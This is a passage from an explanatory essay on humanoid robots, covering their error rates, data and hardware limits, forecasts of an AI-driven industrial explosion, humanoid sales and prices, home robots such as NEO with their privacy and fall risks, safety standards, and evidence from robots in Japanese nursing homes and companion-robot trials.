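| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Suppose, for example, that Figure's robot tidied rooms successfully in 56 percent of attempts, its average for all three chores. With 14 toys to collect, it would have handled each one correctly about 96 percent of the time. To succeed in 99 percent of attempts, it would have to make less than one-fiftieth as many mistakes per toy.

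The calculation assumes that the robot can't correct a mistake, but sometimes it can. 智东西 describes how Helix 2.5 missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. A robot that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes completes 99.9 percent of steps, so it gets through 100 steps 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Robots may therefore seem almost useless for long jobs for years, then become useful quite suddenly after a modest improvement. Some mistakes can't be corrected, though, such as dropping a glass or knocking over a child.

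### Touch

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. He now makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but his argument doesn't depend on his business.

He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to capture each. The telephone industry, for instance, had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. No comparable technology can record touch, store it and play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip, and a video of the hand captures nothing that they sense.

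Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. But she still lit the match, and an adult who suddenly loses a sense is worse off than a machine that has learned without it. A reader made a similar point, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. He also asked how a robot without touch would find the right object inside a bag it can't see into.

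The 2026 results don't settle this disagreement. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already listed towels and T-shirts as easy cases because the robot can see whether it has a good grip, needs little force, and only has to be precise to within one to three centimetres. Figure's test accepted a towel if its corners met within an inch (2.5 centimetres), so it fits Holson's description. π0.7 is stronger evidence against Brooks because it can also peel vegetables and make espresso using only cameras and joint positions. Neither model has been shown to fasten buttons or find keys in a bag.

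Rodney Brooks predicted in an essay that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills* (Edwards, 2025) dates the essay to 26 September 2025, so Brooks would be wrong if such a robot were used profitably before late 2035.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data and had taken less than a year to collect. At that pace, he calculated, robots would catch up in about 100,000 years.

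The estimate is useful as a warning but not as a forecast, because data collection can speed up and nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. A robot model built on a language model starts with concepts such as "shirt", so it doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. Variety may also matter more than quantity. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did much worse at new tasks when they removed the most varied fifth of their data than when they removed a random fifth.

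Figure is trying to close the gap by paying people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the company plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year. Леви writes that more than 86,000 people take part each week and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it gains 2,100 years of video a year and would take about 48 years to reach 100,000 years of video.

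Goldberg had in mind data that includes motor commands, and he thought nobody would be able to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. But Figure's comparison suggests that robots can benefit from video anyway. The two versions of its model had the same design and the same training in the three chores. The only difference was that one had first learned from human video, and it succeeded about six times as often.

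Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and use the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sort packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, but he recommends combining machine learning with conventional engineering until there is enough data. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists about which approach deserves more effort.

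### Hands, batteries and falls

Robots are also limited by the durability of their hands, which more data won't improve. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Factories mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers, and all the arms in the π0.7 tests had two-fingered grippers. These grippers can fold a shirt, but many human tools require more fingers.

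Battery life also limits humanoids. Most run for only a few hours on a charge, so they need battery swaps or breaks to recharge during a full shift. Factories can still use them by buying spare batteries or extra robots, but this adds to the cost.

Falls are harder to deal with. A walking humanoid keeps its balance with powerful motors, and if it falls, its metal legs can swing with great force. The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and Brooks concludes that it involves at least eight times as much energy. For a simple fall the factor is closer to 16, because the weight also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking.

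Someone apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied under the essay that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that can safely work beside people in industry. That period ends in the autumn of 2027. Using wheels instead of legs would remove much of the danger sooner, but the robots couldn't climb stairs. Brooks expects robots with wheels to come to be called "humanoids".

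### Why the lag might be short

Robot models have recently begun improving much faster. Playground measures the odds that the best model outscores π0, a leading robot model from 2024, on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026, and reached roughly 100 to 1 in November. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. The earlier rise from 17 to 25 percent took a year.

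The five-week figure is based on less than three months of data, and most of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. The odds are also a poor measure of usefulness, because a model can beat π0 almost every time and still fail most of the hardest tasks. Playground calculates that within a year the best model would finish about nine in ten of those tasks if the recent pace continued, but only about a quarter at the older pace.

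The two models at the top of the index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are general language models that control robots by writing code. Among the 21 language models in the index, those that are better at programming usually control robots better too. If automated research produces models that program much better, robots may also improve, without decades of demonstrations. But the top two models control robots better than expected from their programming scores. Playground believes that their developers trained them specifically for robots, though its public data isn't enough to confirm this.

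AI could also help design and train robots. Goldberg describes two major unsolved problems, simulating contact accurately and recovering precise movements from video. Both are largely software problems, and researchers can check many attempted solutions against existing recordings. An AI that solved them could produce training data from simulators and video archives, which would close most of the data gap without anyone steering a robot.

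Hardware would improve more slowly. AI might design a better robot hand in a day, but testing whether it lasts 10,000 working hours would take almost fourteen months of non-stop use. Engineers can test many designs at the same time, or wear the hands out faster by applying more force than normal, but they still have to build each hand and wait for it to break.

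## How fast robots could multiply

If robots could do every job in a factory, they could build more robots, and their number would no longer depend on the supply of human workers. This is the idea behind the industrial explosion, accelerating growth of physical production in which robots and AI build more robots, factories and power plants. Supporters of this idea estimate that the number of machines would double about once a year at first, but they assume robots far more capable than those of 2026. Economists disagree about whether the rest of the economy would grow as fast as the number of machines.

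### From directed workers to self-copying factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, because directing people requires only better software. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would use the recordings to advise each person and reorganise whole factories.

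Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers closer to the standard of today's best would produce twice as much, and better-run firms three times as much. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down. But top firms are ahead partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers and better-run firms counts some of the same advantage twice.

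Robots would then gradually take over the physical work, leaving people with the tasks at which they still had the biggest advantage. Once machines could do all of that work, they could reproduce collectively. Some factories would make parts for machines, and those machines would make parts for other factories.

To start this loop and produce an industrial explosion, machines must maintain the factories and produce the parts and materials, as well as help assemble the robots. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble robots for more than twenty years, but people still maintain its plants and work for the suppliers of its chips, steel and bearings.

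The last stage Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. They expect this stage to be faster because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones. Nanotechnology is much more speculative than robot factories, and the one-year estimate doesn't depend on it.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar start with how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022 American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. They added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of their products minus the cost of the materials and parts they bought. If they had put all of that into new factories, they would have matched their existing stock in

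5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think AI could run factories well enough to cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The calculation covers only manufacturing. Doubling the number of factories doubles the ore, electricity and transport they need, so mines, power stations and railways have to grow too. The $5.4 trillion doesn't include their equipment.

A second calculation estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because today's robot prices don't cover building new factories, and factories take more than a few weeks to build. They then shorten it to about a year or less,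 because AI would replace the managers and engineers whose pay is part of the robot's cost. They trust this method less than the other. It also values the robot's work at today's wages, though competition among millions of robots would probably make that work cheaper.

The note, which describes itself as rough, gives two different estimates of the initial doubling time: about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots had most recently taken six years to double.

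*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the robot makers' suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from each of the others. If robot makers need more steel, the tables show how much electricity and ore the steelmakers need, and what the electricity and ore producers need in turn. Binder combines these with tables of the equipment each industry uses, then applies a method that von Neumann developed for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

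He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result, because robots and chips make up only a small part of total output. The economy grows slowly today because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months.

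Binder's figures come from 2017, when companies had organised production around human workers, so he considers them conservative. They support the claim that growth would be fast once machines did everything, but they don't show that machines will do everything soon. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the bottleneck. Brooks would dispute this, since he thinks nobody has yet built a robot hand good enough for general industrial work.

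### Why factories can't copy themselves as fast as software

A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost immediately. Davidson and Hadshar expect that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even if somebody designed a perfect one tomorrow. They also think robot technology improves more slowly. AI software doubles in efficiency in a year or less and chips double their performance per dollar in about two years, while they estimate a doubling time of one to four years for robots.

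Each part of the supply chain adds a delay. A mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began large-scale production in late 2024. Car factories can be quicker; Tesla built one in Shanghai in less than a year. All of them need machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut precise metal parts, including parts for other machine tools. Binder expects these tools to be in short supply at first.

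He also modelled what would happen if AGI arrived today. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

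Construction delays slow this kind of growth but do not stop it. Suppose the stock of machines would double in one year if new factories could start work immediately. The doubling time rises to about 19 months if each factory takes a year to build, and to just over three years if each takes five.

Binder doesn't expect raw materials to prevent the explosion. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. But even a cheap input can hold up production if it's missing. Rare-earth magnets are a small part of a robot's cost, but its motors won't work without them. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on the magnets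 were affecting work on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

The case for a self-reinforcing loop is in one respect stronger for physical industry than for software. Self-improving software speeds up only if the returns to research effort are above 1, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. But factories that can copy themselves grow exponentially even if nobody discovers anything new. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why they find the physical case stronger.

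Growth would also accelerate if practice made robots cheaper to build. In most industries that Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. For robots, they expect this to take one to five doublings. They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce this quickly when food is plentiful, but robots, unlike animals, would have to build chip plants to multiply.

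### Robots and their prices in 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. That was 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for moving goods (IFR, 2026).

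There are far fewer humanoids. Three research firms counted the number shipped or installed in 2025, and got different answers:

- about 13,000, according to Omdia's figures in Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*;
- 16,000, in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025);
- about 18,000, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026).

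The firms may define "humanoid" differently, but either way the number is rising quickly. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026.

Most of these robots do no work that would help build another robot. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Humanoids in industry are still mostly in trials, a Counterpoint analyst says in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). One of the largest customers is a chain of Chinese theme parks, which expects to have about 1,000 robots by the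 end of the year.

IDC put worldwide revenue from humanoids at about $440 million in 2025, which works out to roughly $24,000 per robot. Unitree, one of the largest makers, had a similar average of about $23,000, based on the 868 million yuan for more than 5,500 robots reported in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus.

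Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. If it worked at half their speed for 16 hours a day, it would take about four months, not counting repairs and electricity. So price is not the main obstacle. Even a cheap robot saves little money if it often needs a person to finish its job. Most of the robots behind these average prices also weren't meant to replace a worker.

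### Fifteen doublings to a billion

About 20,000 humanoids of the current generation existed at the end of 2025. A billion is 50,000 times as many, so getting there takes about 15.6 doublings.

| Time for the number to double | Time from 20,000 to one billion |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.9 years |
| 1 year at first, then faster as costs fall | 4.7 years |
| 1 year | 15.6 years |
| 2 years | 31 years |
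| 7 years, close to the recent pace for industrial robots | 109 years |

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. Starting from the roughly 58,000 humanoids that existed by the end of September 2026 reduces the number of doublings needed by only about one and a half.

The 4.7-year case assumes that costs halve after every three doublings, the figure Davidson and Hadshar give for the whole economy. Each doubling then takes 79 percent as long as the one before. Factories would have to make half a billion humanoids during the last full doubling, which would take about two weeks. The world's carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year, so the formula is clearly no longer useful by then.

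Doubling once a year is easier to imagine, though growing from 500 million robots to a billion would still mean building 500 million in a year. At 70 kilograms each, those new robots would weigh 35 million tonnes, roughly a quarter as much as a year's new vehicles. If a billion robots each used 500 watts around the clock, they would need about a seventh of the world's present electricity. Neither the materials nor the electricity looks impossible to supply. The supply of precise gears, motors and chips might limit production more, because a robot needs many more of these for its weight than a car does.

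Ordinary market forecasts also predict fast growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that annual shipments of humanoids will pass 510,000 by 2030, which means doubling about once a year. Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports that Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, which means doubling every 16 months. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, in a market worth about $5 trillion a year. The number in use would have to double every 19 months for 25 years.

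Morgan Stanley's average pace is therefore not much slower than the one in Binder's calculation, but the growth has a different cause. In an ordinary forecast, companies make humanoids much as they make cars, and sales level off once most customers who want one have one. In an industrial explosion, the robots staff the factories, so building more of them raises the capacity to build everything else. A few years of rapid growth from a tiny base could happen in either case. Better evidence of an industrial explosion would be factories that expand without hiring people, both in robot making and in the industries that supply it.

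Many of these forecasters have a commercial interest in what they predict. Investment banks earn fees when companies sell shares. One such bank, RBC Capital Markets, puts the potential market for humanoids at $9 trillion by 2050. Research firms sell their reports to the technology industry. The IFR's president is an executive at Teradyne Robotics, according to IFR's *Jane Heffner is New President of International Federation of Robotics* (2026). The federation's forecast is modest, though, with yearly installations of industrial robots rising about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

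Unitree sold shares in August at 219 times its 2025 earnings, a price that makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. But the company warns in its prospectus that large-scale commercial adoption remains uncertain, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026). Davidson, Hadshar and Binder work for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, not for companies that sell robots, and an industrial explosion would make those organisations' work more urgent.

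### Whether the whole economy would explode

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave the main economic argument for very fast growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In a standard model, output depends on machines, workers and technology:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^(1/3) · *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. If a country doubles *K* but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26 percent. The next doubling of machines costs twice as much and again adds only 26 percent, so investment alone can't keep growth going.

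In this argument, if machines can do the workers' jobs, a country can manufacture *L* as well. Doubling both doubles output. The extra output can go into the next doubling, so the economy can grow exponentially with no new technology. If machines also do the research, *A* rises too. Doubling the machines then more than doubles output, so each doubling can come sooner than the last and growth explodes.

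Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as about ten times the present rate, or roughly 30 percent a year. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. In 2025 both helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now also have a commercial interest in the subject.

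Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. A simple example shows how a slow task can hold back everything else. Suppose that a town has 100 building workers. Fifty make parts and fifty assemble them on site, and the town completes 50 houses a year. Robots then learn to make the parts but can't do the site work. The fifty workers they replace move to the building sites, so the town completes 100 houses a year. After that, adding more robots would only produce unused parts. If site workers become 1 percent more productive each year, the number of houses built annually also grows by 1 percent a year.

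Extra parts can often make up for some of a shortage of site work, for instance if factories deliver whole rooms instead of single beams, but the example assumes they can't. The next table keeps site work at its original level of 1 and shows output under different assumptions about how easily parts can replace it.

| Supply of parts | Can't replace site work | Can replace some of it | Can replace it easily |
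|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |

In the middle case output never more than doubles. Quiggin and Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion about cheap computing.

Binder replies that even if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it runs short of labour. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining task by then. This argument works if most people can learn that task. It is less convincing if the task needs rare skills, such as repairing the machines that print chips, or if the obstacle is a fixed wait for a safety test.

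Governments might also refuse to allow it. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that permitted the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. A ban by the United States alone would not affect most of today's production. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

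The two sides of the economic dispute are closer than they seem. Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth could explode in their model if machines took over every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu treat bottlenecks as an open question. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product, which values goods at their prices. If robots made cars almost free, people would spend more of their money on things that were still scarce, such as live music or human babysitters. The number of factories could then double every year while measured economic growth stayed much lower.

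## Robots in homes, care and the law

Forecasts of a billion robots often describe machines doing housework and caring for old people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and change beds, so the staff finally have time to talk to residents. In 2026 the best-known household humanoid still needed a remote human operator for unfamiliar chores, and the clearest benefits in care homes came from much simpler devices, such as fall sensors.

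Better AI makes the 2036 scene more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Even if a superintelligent program could plan every household chore perfectly, a family would still have to afford the robot's body, trust it near a toddler and want it in the house. The program might design a lighter or cheaper body, but the family would decide whether to have one.

Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in our daily lives within five to ten years, or roughly between 2031 and 2036. Three years ago he would have said "probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago he would have said maybe ten years, or about 2034. His estimate has therefore hardly changed over the last two years, despite rapid progress in AI.

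### A humanoid for $20,000

NEO is a household humanoid from the Californian company 1X. In the October 2025 launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Employees called "1X Experts" steer it through other chores, which also produces training data. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle any task longer than 30 seconds alone. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X has initially blocked all cooking.

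There are no independent reports from owners yet, so the best outside evidence is a press test from before the launch. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters, and SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the robot didn't complete a single task on its own. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. Smartmania reports that in an early press test, also with a human in control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has since said that NEO would do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first.

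The humanoid robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). At $30 an hour, $499 would also pay for almost 17 hours of human cleaning a month. Unlike a cleaner, NEO is available every day, but its battery lasts only about four hours and it needs help cleaning the bathroom.

1X aims to build 10,000 robots in the first year at its factory in Hayward, California. The first of these will go to the company's own testing programmes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. 1X plans to make its first private deliveries at the end of 2026, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Customers outside the US will get theirs in 2027 at the earliest.

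Cheaper robots are already reaching buyers in China. PrimeBOT began delivering two models in October 2026 at a starting price of about $3,000, and had built 10,000 robots by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The report describes such products as companions and assistants but gives no evidence that they can do household chores. In the same report, Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing expects shops and other commercial services to adopt robots faster than households. This seems reasonable, because a shop can give a robot one repetitive job and pay staff to watch it.

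### Who looks through the cameras

A remote operator sees and hears the home through NEO's cameras and microphones. 1X requires the owner to schedule each session and give the operator access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. Owners can refuse to share data, mark rooms the robot may not enter, and have the software blur people in the picture. Smartmania points out that the blurring doesn't hide letters left on a table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter.

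Home robots can record what happens around them, and the recordings can be used to train other robots. This weakens the comparison defenders make with cleaners and plumbers, whom people already let into their homes but who don't normally record their visits. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labelled images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had posted some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private online groups. The households had agreed to collect data for the manufacturer, but they could hardly have expected workers to share the images this way.

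Hacking is more dangerous when the machine has arms. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker within range could take complete control of one robot and use it to infect others nearby. More intelligent software might find such flaws sooner, but attackers can use that software too.

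### Falls, and the missing safety standards

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If its balance system fails, it can trap whatever is underneath, including a pet or a small child. NEO is much safer in this respect because it has a soft body and weighs 30 kilograms. Its fall releases a little under half as much energy as an average humanoid's.

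When a robot arm in a factory malfunctions, someone presses a button that cuts the power, and the arm stops. A walking robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone nearby. Leaving the power on can also be dangerous. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection at a Beijing conference in 2026, collapsed and kept jerking on the floor until staff pinned it down to switch it off.

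The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers only workplaces closed to the public, so it won't apply to robots in homes. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, so the finished standard is unlikely before the middle of 2028.

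Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, from 2014. In June, its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) says the revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. ISO leaves enforcement of all its standards to governments, so the complaint about enforcement is unfair. The lack of limits and tests matters more, because two manufacturers could assess the same risk, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the standard.

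In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards. Care is especially difficult because the rules for robots that work beside people aim to avoid contact or limit its force, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to hold them firmly. Rachman and colleagues imagine a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 100 of them wrong. If one mistake in a thousand injured somebody, a care home with one such robot would have an injury every ten days on average.

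### What robots did in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the longest experience with robots in care and a strong reason to want them, since its government expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used a national survey from 2017 to study the robots' early use. The robots in the survey included devices that help staff lift residents or help residents move about, and systems for monitoring or communication. Some, such as a sensor that alerts staff when a resident has slipped out of bed, hardly fit the popular idea of a robot.

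Eggleston and colleagues compared staffing in homes between Japanese prefectures that subsidised robots and those that didn't. The subsidies typically paid half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because well-run homes may both buy more robots and keep more staff. If a prefecture's subsidy plan was unrelated to how well its homes were run, staffing differences that follow the subsidies should come from the robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had looked similar beforehand, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

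Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports on about 860 care homes. Those that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff. Their total employment was about 26 percent higher, with 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time.

These figures are surprisingly large. In an earlier comparison by three of the same researchers, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 percent more staff, according to Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*. By the newer figures, a home with 50 employees would have to hire 13 more, even though the government fixes its prices and most homes are nearly full. Robots may have made part-time work easier, so that more people shared a similar number of hours. Or the subsidies may have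 coincided with some other difference between prefectures. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size, and the study gives no sign that robots pushed workers out.

The better evidence on residents comes from *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), which used surveys from 2020 and 2022. Homes with robots physically restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying too long in one position. Staff also shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*, from I Advance Senior Care, reports that monitoring robots had the strongest links with better care, though the sample was small. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston add that homes with mobility robots had more falls. Perhaps frail residents who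 had stayed in their chairs began to walk, in which case the falls were partly a result of greater independence.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes watching care workers try out three robots in a Japanese nursing home. He concluded that the robots created new work and left less time for talking to residents. Staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements before the residents would join in. Paro, a furry robot seal, also needed supervision, because one resident kept trying to skin it and another wouldn't eat or go to bed without it.

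His findings may help explain why the surveys found more staff in homes with robots, since people may be needed to move, clean and supervise the machines. But the extra work wouldn't explain why those homes also found it easier to keep their employees. Eggleston and colleagues note that few studies have found technology consistently reducing the workload of care staff. The type of machine probably matters most, since a bed sensor saves a worker the walk to check on a sleeping resident, while Pepper needed a worker to make it useful.

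### Trials of companion robots

Paro and similar machines respond to touch and voice but do no physical work. Their makers hope they comfort people who are lonely or have dementia. Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) divided 38 nursing-home residents in the United States into three groups. One had weekly visits from a living dog, another had weekly visits from Sony's robot dog Aibo, and the third had no dog visits. Both groups with visits became less lonely than the third, and the researchers found no significant difference between the dog and the robot. In New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) ran a twelve-week trial with 40 residents, and those who spent time with Paro also became less lonely than the others.

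Neither trial separates the effect of the robot from the effect of having something new to hold and talk about. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested for this difference with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some had a Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, some had the same seal with its electronics switched off, and some had their usual care. After ten weeks, the working Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did. But compared with the switched-off seal, its only advantage was that people looked at it and talked to it more. A working Paro costs about $6,000, so a care home might get much of the benefit from a good soft toy.

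The evidence for larger claims is weaker. New York State gave hundreds of older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, and its Office for the Aging reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness. The figure is based on users' own reports, with no comparison group. People who disliked the device may also have been less likely to keep it and answer questions about it.

### Is it wrong to comfort someone with a machine?

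Amanda and Noel Sharkey, researchers in robotics and ethics at Sheffield, set out the main objections to using robots in elder care in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They worried that families and institutions would use robots as a reason to spend less time with old people. A robot that imitates feelings may also deceive them, and giving a grown woman a toy seal may mean treating her like a child. The Sharkeys accepted that robots could also do good, for example by helping someone live independently for longer.

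The psychologist Sherry Turkle, who studied the robot seal Paro in American homes for the elderly, objects to it even when it comforts people. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes Miriam, a 72-year-old woman whose son had broken off contact with her. Miriam stroked the seal and consoled it because she thought it was sad too, and she seemed to feel better. Turkle was troubled because the machine did not understand what it means to lose a son, and because the people nearby could leave the listening to the robot.

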